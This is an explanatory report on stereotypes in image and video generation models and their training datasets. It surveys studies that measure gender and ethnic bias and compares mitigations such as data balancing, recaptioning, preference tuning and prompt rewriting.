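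Checking a dataset for every possible association would produce "an intractably large number of results", according to *SoUnD Framework*, a Google Research guide to analysing how datasets depict people (Díaz, Dev and colleagues, 2023). Developers therefore have to decide in advance which stereotypes to look for. Deleting the ones they find can also make underrepresentation worse. In a large collection of web text, Díaz and colleagues found that words for old age often appeared with words such as "dementia". Removing those passages would leave even fewer mentions of older people, who are already underrepresented.

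Balancing the data also requires a target. Half of the nurses pictured could be men, or the share of men could match the workforce, but then somebody has to choose a country and a year. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026) point out in *Unmasking LAION-5B* that no single mix is best for every use and that perfect balance may not always give the fairest model.

Filters can remove some demeaning material one item at a time. A racist caricature or a caption with a racial slur is offensive whatever else is in the dataset. Text classifiers can find many such captions, though Díaz and colleagues note that detecting hateful symbols and memes in images is still a research problem. Removing single items can sometimes weaken a wider pattern. In LAION-400M, many words for sexual identities appear mostly with sexual topics, and a filter for sexual content would remove much of this material. But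 Díaz and colleagues warn that it could also remove nearly half of the captions containing some of those words.

### Counting 200 million people

To find patterns like the one among the nurses, researchers need to know who is in the pictures, and web captions often lack that information. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) therefore labelled the people in the 91% of the dataset's images that they could still download.

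Software first drew a box around every person it detected. After discarding boxes too small to judge, the team had about 200 million people in 108 million images. Three vision-language models then labelled the apparent gender of people in a sample of 3 million boxes. The team trained a smaller classifier on 100,000 boxes, nearly all of which had the same label from all three models, and ran it on all 200 million. The team built a second classifier for seven ethnic groups in a similar way, starting from images whose captions mentioned a related country or term.

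About 42% of the people were labelled as men and 35% as women, with the rest unclear or mixed. White people made up about 28%, four times as many as the next largest group, Black people. For more than half of the people, the classifier found no clear sign of ethnicity.

Girrbach and colleagues then selected the images whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words and compared each group's share of those images with its usual share.

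| Group, as labelled by the classifier | Change in share with crime words |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

A group that makes up 2% of the people in the dataset and 6% of those pictured with crime words would have a figure of +200%. A large group's figure can't rise that far. For example, men are already more than half of the people with a clear gender label, so their share could not double.

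These captions aren't necessarily hateful or even wrong. A crime word could refer to a suspect, a victim, a detective or a film character. Many of the captions may be ordinary news reports, which a filter for hateful text should keep. The harm comes from how often a model learns to connect certain people with crime.

Girrbach and colleagues generated a description of each person and searched the descriptions for topics that were unusually common for each group. Weapons and the military stood out for Middle Eastern men, markets and fruit for Southeast Asian women, and pregnancy and flowers for White women. There is nothing wrong with a single photograph of a Thai woman at a market, but a model that has learned from few other pictures of Southeast Asian women will tend to show them at markets.

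Removing abuse images and suspected pornography from LAION-5B did not give it a balanced mix of people. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues analysed about 80,000 faces from the cleaned version that LAION released in 2024. Most were male, 50% to 60% were White, and adults aged 20 to 39 were heavily overrepresented. Women were concentrated in the younger age groups. The team didn't analyse the original version, so the study can't show whether cleaning changed the mix.

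It also measured how strongly each expression was associated with each gender, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (the strongest possible). Men and anger scored 0.42. If men are 59% of the faces, that score means they are about 76% of the angry ones, but no filter would remove an image just because it shows an angry man.

### How closely do models follow these counts?

Girrbach and colleagues also tested whether their counts predict what a model draws. They used more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "client". For each word, they took the images that had it in the caption and showed only men or only women, and calculated the share showing women. They then had two early versions of Stable Diffusion draw 100 people for each word and calculated the share of women again.

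Each word gives one point on a graph, and the team fitted a straight line through the points. The usual measure of fit is

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is the share of women in the model's images for a word, ŷ is the share the line predicts from the data, and ȳ is the average of y over all words. R² was 0.64 for one version and 0.63 for the other. For a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M, R² ranged from 0.57 to 0.71, depending on the test images. Girrbach and colleagues summarise this by saying that 60% to 70% of gender bias is predictable from the data.

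The counts explain about 64% of the variance between words in how often the model draws women. Variance is based on squared differences, so the typical error in predicting a single word is still about 60% as large as it would be from always guessing the average. R² also doesn't measure the overall level of bias. If a model drew women 20 percentage points less often than they appear in the data for every word, the line would shift down and fit perfectly.

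The figure doesn't prove that balancing the data would remove 64% of the bias, either, because nobody retrained the models on balanced data. The two Stable Diffusion versions were also trained on parts of LAION-5B, not on the dataset the team labelled. Still, a correlation this strong across so many words is good evidence that bias in the output largely follows bias in the data.

Replacing the straight line with a curve improved the fit by only one to three points. Some of the remaining variance may come from indirect associations. If "toolbox" often appears with men and "mechanic" often appears with "toolbox", a model could connect mechanics with men even if the training data contains few pictures of male mechanics. Girrbach and colleagues did not model such chains.

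The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with non-White people. At the dataset's average rates, 100 people pictured with a given word would include about seven labelled as Black and fewer from any other minority, so one or two pictures more or less would change a group's share considerably. The rarest groups in the data are therefore the hardest to check for stereotypes.

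### Labels record what people look like

The labels describe how people appear in a picture, not how they identify, and observers often disagree about appearance. When two people labelled the apparent ethnicity of people in 648 images, their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.654. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is the observed agreement, and c is the agreement expected if both people had labelled at random. If they used all eight labels (seven groups plus "unclear") about equally often, c would be 1/8, and a kappa of 0.654 would mean they agreed on about 70% of the images.

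The classifier agreed with the human labelers almost as well (0.638) as they did with each other. Better software would therefore not help much, because the pictures often contain no clear answer. Disagreement was high among the White, Latino and Middle Eastern labels, so the group with the largest figure for crime words is also one of the less certain ones. The classifier was also trained on images chosen by their captions, and may rely partly on clothing or setting. If it labels men in desert uniforms as Middle Eastern too readily, some of the link with crime comes from the classifier, though this is unlikely to explain a tripling.

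The gender labels are more reliable. The classifier never confused men with women in this check, although it sometimes guessed gender from clothes when a person was mostly hidden.

Programs that estimate gender and race from faces can disagree. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues ran two widely used face-analysis programs on the same faces. One classed 57% to 61% of them as male, and the other more than 70%. One program found slightly more Black women than expected, and the other found fewer than expected. A developer who balanced the data according to one program could therefore make it less balanced according to the other.

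The counts don't show people who fall outside the categories. Both studies used only two genders, so non-binary people get a wrong label or none, and nobody can measure how the data depicts them. The seven ethnic groups don't include Indigenous peoples or people of mixed ancestry.

Religion, disability and sexuality often can't be identified from a photograph without relying on stereotypical signs. In *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation*, Park, Min and colleagues (2026) found that image models gave a Jewish character a kippah and a person with a mental illness purple hair. A classifier that looked for signs like these would count people who fit the stereotype and miss everyone else in the group.

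### Do models exaggerate the bias in their data?

Friedrich and others reported in 2023 that Stable Diffusion exaggerates the bias in its training data, an effect researchers call bias amplification. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, argue that much of the apparent amplification comes from comparing the wrong things.

They compared pictures from Stable Diffusion with its training images for 62 occupations, using short prompts such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". If G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T the percentage in the training images, amplification is

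A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

Women were 25% of the engineers in the training images but only 10% of those in the generated images, a gap of 15 percentage points. Many of the training captions mentioned gender, though, while the prompts did not. Women were 40% of the engineers in training images whose captions mentioned gender and 10% in the rest, the same share as in the generated images.

This happens because people tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Captions included the gender of 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones. Seshadri and colleagues therefore made the captions and prompts more alike in several ways and measured the average amplification each time.

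| Comparison | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.6 points |
| Only captions without gender words | 8.7 points |
| Only captions most similar to the prompts | 6.8 points |
| Both restrictions | 4.4 points |
| Training captions used as prompts | 0.7 points |

The last row makes the model look slightly better than it is, because more than half of the captions mention gender and the model nearly always depicts the gender they mention. For captions without gender words, the figure was 2.1 points. Either way, the model mostly reproduces what it learned for each kind of caption.

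This changes the explanation more than the images users get, because people do write short prompts, and someone who asks for an engineer still gets a woman only one time in ten. The difference in captions also makes the data harder to balance. Suppose captions for nurses follow the same pattern as those for mechanics, with the genders reversed. Of the 1,000 captions, 630 for women and 32 for men would say only "nurse". Counting each man nine times would balance the whole set, but men would still make up only 31% of these plain captions. A model that had learned them well would draw a man less than a third of the time for the prompt "a nurse".

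The wording of a prompt can reverse the bias. "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly images of men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly images of women. A single bias score therefore depends heavily on which prompts the testers chose.

### Does more data help?

The evidence on dataset size is mixed, and it comes from CLIP models, which classify images rather than generate them. It is still relevant because many image generators rely on CLIP. In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) compared CLIP models of the same design trained on LAION-400M and on LAION-2B-en, which is about five times as large. Each model matched each of 597 portraits to one of eight labels, including "human being", "criminal" and several animals. All the people in the portraits had neutral expressions and wore the same grey T-shirt.

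With the larger dataset, the large models' average probability for "criminal" rose by 65% for Black men and 69% for Latino men. In the smaller models, it fell by 20% for Black men and 47% for Latino men. The earlier paper *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) reported only a rise in the average score for "criminal", from 0.22 to 0.65 for Black men.

All the large models in the 2024 comparison had the same design, so it is too early to conclude that large models in general get worse with more data. LAION also used a looser CLIP cutoff for the larger dataset, which may have contributed to the worse results. The only inoffensive label available was "human being", so the rates are a poor guide to how often CLIP would call somebody a criminal in ordinary use. But the results are evidence against the idea that stereotypes will average out once a dataset is large enough.

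### Stereotypes in current image models

Before labelling LAION-400M, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) measured stereotypes in the output of image generators. In *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, they gave five open-weight models 3,217 prompts about "a person" doing an activity, in a place, with an object or in a job. They kept about 2.3 million images that clearly showed only men or only women.

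Women appeared in 88% of the pictures of baby care and 83% of those about shopping, but in 8% of those about car maintenance and 3% of those about mowing. For most places, the models drew mainly men. Some of these differences reflect real life, since surveys find that men do most of the mowing. But women appeared in only 9% of the pictures of computer gaming, although research cited by Girrbach and colleagues found that the idea that gamers are predominantly male is more stereotype than fact.

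The five models gave similar results, but they came from only two companies, Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, and all date from 2024. Park and colleagues tested newer closed models, including OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and Google's Nano Banana 2. They wrote prompts that described two people, such as a truck driver and an optometrist, without specifying which one failed at a task. They then judged whether each picture followed the stereotype, reversed it or did neither.

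On average, 25.9% of the closed models' photographs followed the stereotype. The rate was 9.6 points higher for storyboards and 18.2 points higher for comics. Park and colleagues conclude that stories reveal bias that doesn't show in single pictures. But a story also forces the model to give somebody the bad role, so fewer results are neutral. The published rates imply that about 42% of the comics made from English prompts followed the stereotype and about 41% reversed it, so the models barely favoured it. With Korean prompts, about 46% followed it and 34% reversed it, a clearer preference for the stereotype.

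Counting who gets which role also misses part of the problem. In the comics, the truck driver failed because of confusion or incompetence, while the optometrist failed because of a busy schedule.

Two older open-weight models, FLUX.1-Dev and SDXL, scored close to zero for bias, mostly because they couldn't follow the prompts well enough to depict the situation. Weak models can also score misleadingly well on unsafe content.

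### Stereotypes in video

*Gender Bias in Text-to-Video Generation Models* (Nadeem, Sohail and colleagues, 2025) reported significant gender bias in OpenAI's first Sora soon after its release. *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (Sun, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) measured bias in Sora in more detail, using 3,660 videos. For each of 17 occupations, the researchers generated 30 videos of a face on a grey background, then used CLIP to measure whether these were more similar to videos of men or women, and of White or Black people.

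The results closely tracked US employment, with a correlation of 0.93 for the percentage of men in each job and 0.83 for the percentage of White workers. The jobs therefore fell in nearly the same order in Sora's results as in the statistics, though the correlations don't show that the proportions matched. Even the five jobs the team had chosen as typically Black, such as bus driver and janitor, were on average closer to the videos of White people.

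CLIP has biases of its own, and work clothes can distort its scores. For three typically male jobs, human raters saw men in more than 27 of the 30 videos, but CLIP measured only a small or medium association with men. Its scores may therefore underestimate the real gender skew.

Open-weight video models have similar defaults. In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tested four of them with 42 everyday activities. When the prompt mentioned only "a person", over 90% of the people in videos from one model, ModelScope, appeared to be White. When the prompt gave an ethnicity but no gender, all four models generated mostly men.

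Some of this bias enters after the main training, so filtering the original dataset can't remove it. Developers often tune a finished model with a scoring program that has learned which pictures people prefer. Cai and colleagues compared two models with their tuned versions and found that the share of men rose from about 74% to 76% in one pair and from about 88% to 92% in the other. These changes are small, and other differences between the versions could have contributed. But when the researchers tuned a model themselves, the share of men in its videos rose with a scoring program that favoured men and fell with one that favoured women.

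The text encoder is another possible source of stereotypes. In *FAIRT2V*, Zhong, Song and colleagues (2026) measured whether CLIP's encoding of a neutral phrase, such as "a nurse is writing a report", was closer to the male or the female version of the same phrase. They generated 100 videos for each of four jobs with the open-weight model Open-Sora. Most of the CEOs and doctors were men and most of the nurses and teachers were women, which matched the gender each encoding was closer to.

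Zhong and colleagues conclude that the CLIP encoder is the primary source of the bias. Their evidence is thin because they tested only four jobs, and because CLIP and the video model both learned from data with similar stereotypes, so either could produce this pattern alone. But if they are right, a developer could balance the video model's training data and still get mostly male CEOs.

For the newest video models, the evidence is only anecdotal. Park and colleagues made 24 videos with Sora 2 Pro and Veo 3.1, too few to estimate a rate. The truck driver was often the incompetent character, and in one scene Veo added canned laughter after the driver failed. But the models showed a nurse relying on other people more often than they showed a blind person doing so, the reverse of the stereotype being tested.

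## What has been tried against social bias besides removing images, and does it work?

Developers and researchers have tried to reduce stereotypes by balancing the training data, tuning the finished model and rewriting users' prompts. Prompt rewriting has the clearest results so far, but it doesn't change the associations the model has learned. Balancing the data addresses the cause more directly, but the most careful tests of it used models that classify or caption images rather than generate them.

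### Balancing groups within each occupation

Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, trained more than 150 CLIP models to find out how much balancing helps. They define association bias in the data as the gap between two groups in how often a label applies to them:

gap = |P(label, given a woman) − P(label, given a man)|

If 4% of the women in a dataset are nurses and 1% of the men are, the gap is three percentage points. One algorithm reduces such gaps by giving each image-text pair a weight, so that men and women become about equally common both overall and within each occupation. It then uses the weights to decide which pairs to keep. It kept 90% of the data, whereas deleting pictures until male and female nurses were equally common would remove 80% of the pictures of nurses. The loss is probably small because most pairs don't show anyone in a listed occupation.

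Balancing occupations can leave indirect associations in place. For example, a model might connect pilots with men because cockpits look like machines and machines appear mostly with men. The team therefore also balanced related things, such as computers and briefcases. This made the models less likely to favour one gender when a picture gave no clue. But it weakened the correction for occupations, probably because the algorithm couldn't satisfy so many conditions at once.

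In their largest test, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained SigLIP, a newer relative of CLIP, with and without balancing. They showed it one picture of a man and one of a woman and asked which person had a given job. For the job with the widest gap, balancing reduced the difference between the model's chances of picking the man and the woman from 38.8 to 29.9 points on one set of faces, from 38.2 to 33.7 on another, and from 28.4 to 20.5 on more ordinary photographs. On the first set, the model chose the favoured gender 65% of the time instead of 69%, while an unbiased model would choose it 50% of the time. They reasonably conclude that balancing helps but is not enough on its own.

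Balancing didn't make SigLIP worse at other tasks. In earlier tests with CLIP, it had made the model better at classifying objects but worse at matching pictures with captions, because the algorithm had removed some pictures of people.

The timing of balanced training also matters. A general preference for one gender depended mostly on the last data the model trained on, so using balanced data for the final 10% of training corrected much of it. Links between gender and occupation depended instead on how long the model had trained on balanced data in total. If image generators behave the same way, a short round of balanced training at the end won't do much to stop them from depicting pilots as men.

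### What the labels leave out

If a developer balances the training images of nurses so that half show men, the women may still mostly wear pink and hold babies, while the men stand beside equipment in operating theatres. A generator trained on these images could produce equal numbers of male and female nurses and still reproduce the rest of the stereotype.

The developer can balance clothing, settings and poses only if somebody has labelled them. Hirota, Andrews and colleagues (2024) point out in *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough* that a model can also link gender to combinations of objects. Dogs, pizzas and couches may each appear equally often with men and women, while all three together appear mostly with men. Colours and the distance between a person and an object can also indicate gender, and datasets rarely include labels for either.

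To measure the bias that remains after balancing, they trained image classifiers on COCO photographs, covered up the people in the test pictures and had the classifiers predict each person's gender. A classifier that had learned nothing from the surroundings would predict "man" and "woman" equally often, a ratio of 1. The table gives the results for one classifier, with a standard score for how well it recognises objects.

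| Training data | Ratio of gender guesses | Object recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 6.3 | 66.4 |
| Rare combinations repeated | 3.8 | 62.6 |
| Common combinations removed | 2.0 | 58.3 |
| Original photographs plus synthetic versions | 4.6 | 66.9 |
| Synthetic versions only | 1.1 | 66.0 |

Removing pictures reduced the bias more than repeating them did, but it also did the most damage to the classifier.

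For the synthetic versions, an image generator painted a new man or woman over the person in each photograph and left the rest unchanged. Every background then appears with both genders, so nobody has to label what is in it. The generator also introduced stereotypes, so Hirota and colleagues made 30 versions of each picture for each gender and automatically chose the one that best matched the prompt and the original's objects and colours. Human raters judged the objects near the person to be similar to the original in 57% of the chosen pictures, compared with 9% of versions picked at random.

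Adding synthetic pictures to real ones worked much worse than using synthetic pictures alone. COCO has more men than women, so most of the added pictures showed women, and the classifiers learned to treat traces of the painting as a sign of a woman. When the researchers repainted a random body part in each test photograph, one classifier's ratio of "man" to "woman" guesses fell from 3.7 to 1.5, and another's fell from 3.2 to 0.6. The true ratio was 2.3.

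Filling gaps in a dataset with generated pictures of the missing groups could create the same problem. Using only synthetic people avoids it for a classifier, but an image generator trained on them would learn to draw people the way the painting model does.

In *Mitigating stereotypical biases in text to image generative systems*, Runway fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, now an old model, on synthetic pictures that combined many ethnicities, genders, professions and ages. The tuned model generated more women and more people with darker skin. Its score on a measure of group fairness improved by 150% for skin tone and 97.7% for gender, though these percentages don't measure how close it came to an even mix.

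### Changing the captions and keeping the pictures

A developer can also leave the images alone and rewrite their captions. Brack, Katakol and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train your Text-to-Image Model*, tested how much captions affect gender bias. They continued training an early version of Stable Diffusion on the same million images in the same order each time, changing only the captions. They then generated 100 pictures for each of 150 occupations. On average across these occupations, 68% of the people in the training images were men.

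| Captions used in further training | Male share in captions | Male share in generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None (the model before further training) | – | 52% |
| Original web captions | 41% | 62% |
| Long machine-written captions | 68% | 70% |
| Machine-written captions of random length | 67% | 70% |

The captions made a difference of eight points between models trained on identical pictures. But the images seem to matter more, because with the web captions, the share of men in the model's output was much closer to the share in the training pictures than to the share in the captions.

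Accurate captions made the output more male because they described the mostly male pictures faithfully. They can't correct an imbalance in the images, but they should help a developer who has already balanced them. They also don't guarantee that a model's output will match its training data. Fewer than 30% of the psychologists in the training images and captions were men, yet about 80% of the generated psychologists were. Brack and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few psychologists.

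The team didn't test captions written specifically to reduce bias. Such captions could leave out gender words, so that pictures of male nurses are also captioned simply "nurse". But if the developer did this to every caption, the model would have trouble with a prompt for "a male nurse". Machine captions can also make pictures less varied in general. After training only on long captions, the model produced duller and more similar pictures for short prompts, often with plain grey backgrounds. Captions of random length reduced this problem.

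### Tuning the model towards different pictures

Preference tuning, in which a scoring program guides further training of a finished generator, can shift the mix of people it depicts far in either direction. Cai and colleagues tuned one video model with several scoring programs. The table shows the share of men, calculated from their bias scores, in videos whose prompts gave an ethnicity but no gender.

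| Scoring program used for tuning | Share of men |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | 96% |
| PickScore | 69% |
| HPSv2.1 | 61% |
| Built to favour men | 98% |
| Built to favour women | 65% |

According to the paper's abstract, preference tuning strengthens bias, but two of the three ordinary programs made the gender balance much better. The abstract also lists as a drawback that tuning made a person's apparent gender and ethnicity steadier from frame to frame, which makes stereotyped portrayals more persistent. That criticism seems a little harsh, because keeping a character consistent also makes a video better.

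To build the last two programs, Cai and colleagues made 2.94 million pairs of pictures that showed the same activity and ethnicity but different genders, and always marked the same gender as better. They argue that a neutral program would have left the original skew in place, though they didn't test one. The program that favoured women brought the average closer to equal, but it also made some stereotypes worse, since the activities that moved towards women included baking and sweeping.

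Tuning did little to increase ethnic variety. When the prompt mentioned only "a person", two videos of the same activity from the untuned model had about a 14% chance of showing people from different ethnic groups. After tuning with the three ordinary programs, the chance was between 10% and 15%. If seven ethnic groups appeared equally often, it would be 86%.

A program that reduces one kind of bias can worsen another. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) used several scoring programs to improve individual pictures by repeatedly adjusting the random noise from which a generator starts. PickScore, which had made Cai and colleagues' videos more balanced, raised the share of pictures that a classifier labelled at least mildly sexual, by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. With HPS and another program, ImageReward, more than 80% of pictures that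 began with a Black person ended with someone a classifier labelled White, although the prompts didn't mention race.

This method uses the scores more aggressively than ordinary tuning does, and it doesn't change the generator, so the effects may not be the same size in a tuned model. Developers still have reason to check a scoring program for sexualisation and racial bias, as well as gender bias, before they tune a model with it.

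### Rewriting prompts that leave identity open

Changing the prompt takes less work than changing the model. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI had ChatGPT expand vague requests into detailed ones, and tuned ChatGPT's instructions so that the expanded prompts described a wider range of people. A user who asked for a portrait of a veterinarian would then get pictures generated from several different descriptions.

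OpenAI scored how well different versions of this step followed its guidelines. The scores are meaningful only relative to one another. Tuning the instructions raised the score from 60.8 to 64.0. Adding a second language model, which rewrote the prompt a second time, raised it to as much as 77.1. OpenAI launched with the version that scored 64.0 because the extra step would have made the system slower and more complicated.

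Early versions sometimes rewrote too much, adding people to scenes that had none or giving human features to things that weren't human. Describing one person can also change how the model draws another. OpenAI gives the example of a prompt for a woman playing the violin beside a guitarist. When the prompt described the guitarist as Asian, the model tended to draw the violinist as Asian too, but describing the guitarist as African didn't have this effect.

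Many newer generators have a built-in language model that interprets prompts and follows standing instructions called a system prompt. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) found that these instructions affect how biased the pictures are. Its method, FairPro, reduced bias in two such generators, Qwen-Image and SANA1.5, without making them worse at following prompts.

Other methods keep the prompt's wording and adjust the numbers that the text encoder produces from it. In *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization*, Kim, Kim and Baik (2026) do this during image generation and report fairer results on Stable Diffusion than earlier methods that need no retraining. *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) moves the encoded prompt towards different groups before generation. In its tests on FLUX, the unmodified model had severe gender bias for jobs such as carpenter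 and judge, and several methods of this kind made the images more varied.

All these methods mainly control who appears. A rewritten prompt can specify a female truck driver, but the model still determines her clothes, her expression and whether she looks competent. Like output filters, these corrections are easy to leave out of an open-weight model.

### When the correction goes too far

In February 2024, Google paused image generation in its Gemini chatbot after it produced racially diverse pictures of Wehrmacht soldiers and Vikings, and pictures of female popes. Google had designed the system to promote diversity, but it did so even when it was already clear from the request who should appear. *Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025) uses the case to introduce DivBench, a test that penalises both too little and too much diversity.

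DivBench has 60 short descriptions. Twenty leave identity open, such as "farmer" and "CEO". Another 20 imply a gender, such as "pope" and "actress", and the last 20 imply an ethnic background, such as "samurai" and "Maasai person". The team generated 100 pictures for each and had a vision-language model label the people in them. It then calculated two scores:

precision = correct labels / labels that appear in the pictures

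recall = correct labels / labels that should appear

If a model draws only men for "CEO", its gender precision is 100%, because men are a correct answer, but its recall is 50%. If it draws both men and women for "pope", its recall is 100% and its precision is 50%.

Nearly all of the nine models had high precision, so Gemini's mistake was not typical of them. Most, including Google's later Imagen 3, had low recall. Adobe's Firefly had the highest recall, but it also most often added diversity where it didn't belong.

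Friedrich and colleagues then tried three corrections on Stable Diffusion 3.5. One pushed images towards a randomly chosen gender and ethnicity whatever the prompt, so it also altered images of popes. The other two first used a language model to decide which attributes the prompt left open. One then steered the image as it formed, and the other wrote the attributes into the prompt. Rewriting the prompt did best on both precision and recall, which suggests that errors like Gemini's can be avoided without giving up diversity.

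But the test has only 60 descriptions, and many real prompts are less clear-cut than "pope". The formulas also ignore how often each group appears. Read literally, they would give a model full marks for gender if it drew 99 male CEOs and one woman. The answer key also involves judgement. It lists "president of the United States" as male because no woman has held the office, so drawing a fictional future president as a woman would count as a mistake.

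### Which mix of people is the right one?

Even a perfect correction needs a target, and researchers disagree about what it should be. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, therefore let the user choose between equal shares, real-world statistics and a custom mix. A language model looks up the statistics if necessary, and the system divides the pictures among different versions of the prompt in those proportions. If p is a group's share of the pictures and q is its share in the target, the error is

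Σ(p − q)²

In one of the paper's examples, the language model supplied a target for doctors of 55.2% White, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other. The table applies the formula to two hypothetical sets of pictures, one that matches this target and one with equal shares of the four groups.

| Generated doctors | Error against equal shares | Error against the statistics |
|---|---|---|
| 25% from each group | 0 | 0.134 |
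| 55.2% White, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black, 19.3% other | 0.134 | 0 |

Each set is perfectly fair by one standard and equally unfair by the other, and better measurement cannot show which standard is right.

Whether a result counts as bias depends on what it is compared with. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that scoring programs' preferences for men or women in a job tend to follow US employment, and they count this as bias. Someone who wants generated pictures to reflect the workforce might consider the same preferences roughly correct. Cai and colleagues measure video models against equal shares, but they say they do this to expose skew, not to make a claim about how the world is or should be.

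Equal shares are simple, and they avoid suggesting that some people don't belong in a profession. But the target depends on the choice of groups. With the four groups above, a quarter of the doctors should be White, but half should be if the only groups are "White" and "not White".

Real-world shares suit a picture meant to inform, such as an illustration for an article about today's doctors, but they also preserve whatever exclusion produced them. Many prompts, such as "a smiling person", have no statistics to use. For these, Nizam and Davis's system defaults to equal shares of six skin types unless the user chooses something else.

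Letting the user decide works best across different contexts, since a hospital in Lagos and one in Oslo may want different pictures. But a user can choose a stereotyped mix, and Nizam and Davis don't claim to prevent that. Most people will probably never change the setting, so the developer's default will still apply to most pictures. OpenAI acknowledged that DALL·E 3's default might not match the population of "every, or even any, specific culture or geographic region".

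A target also describes a set of pictures, while many users want only one. If a user asks for a picture of one doctor, any person the model draws fits all of these targets, except one that excludes that person's group. The service can meet its target only across many requests, and an individual user can't tell whether it has.
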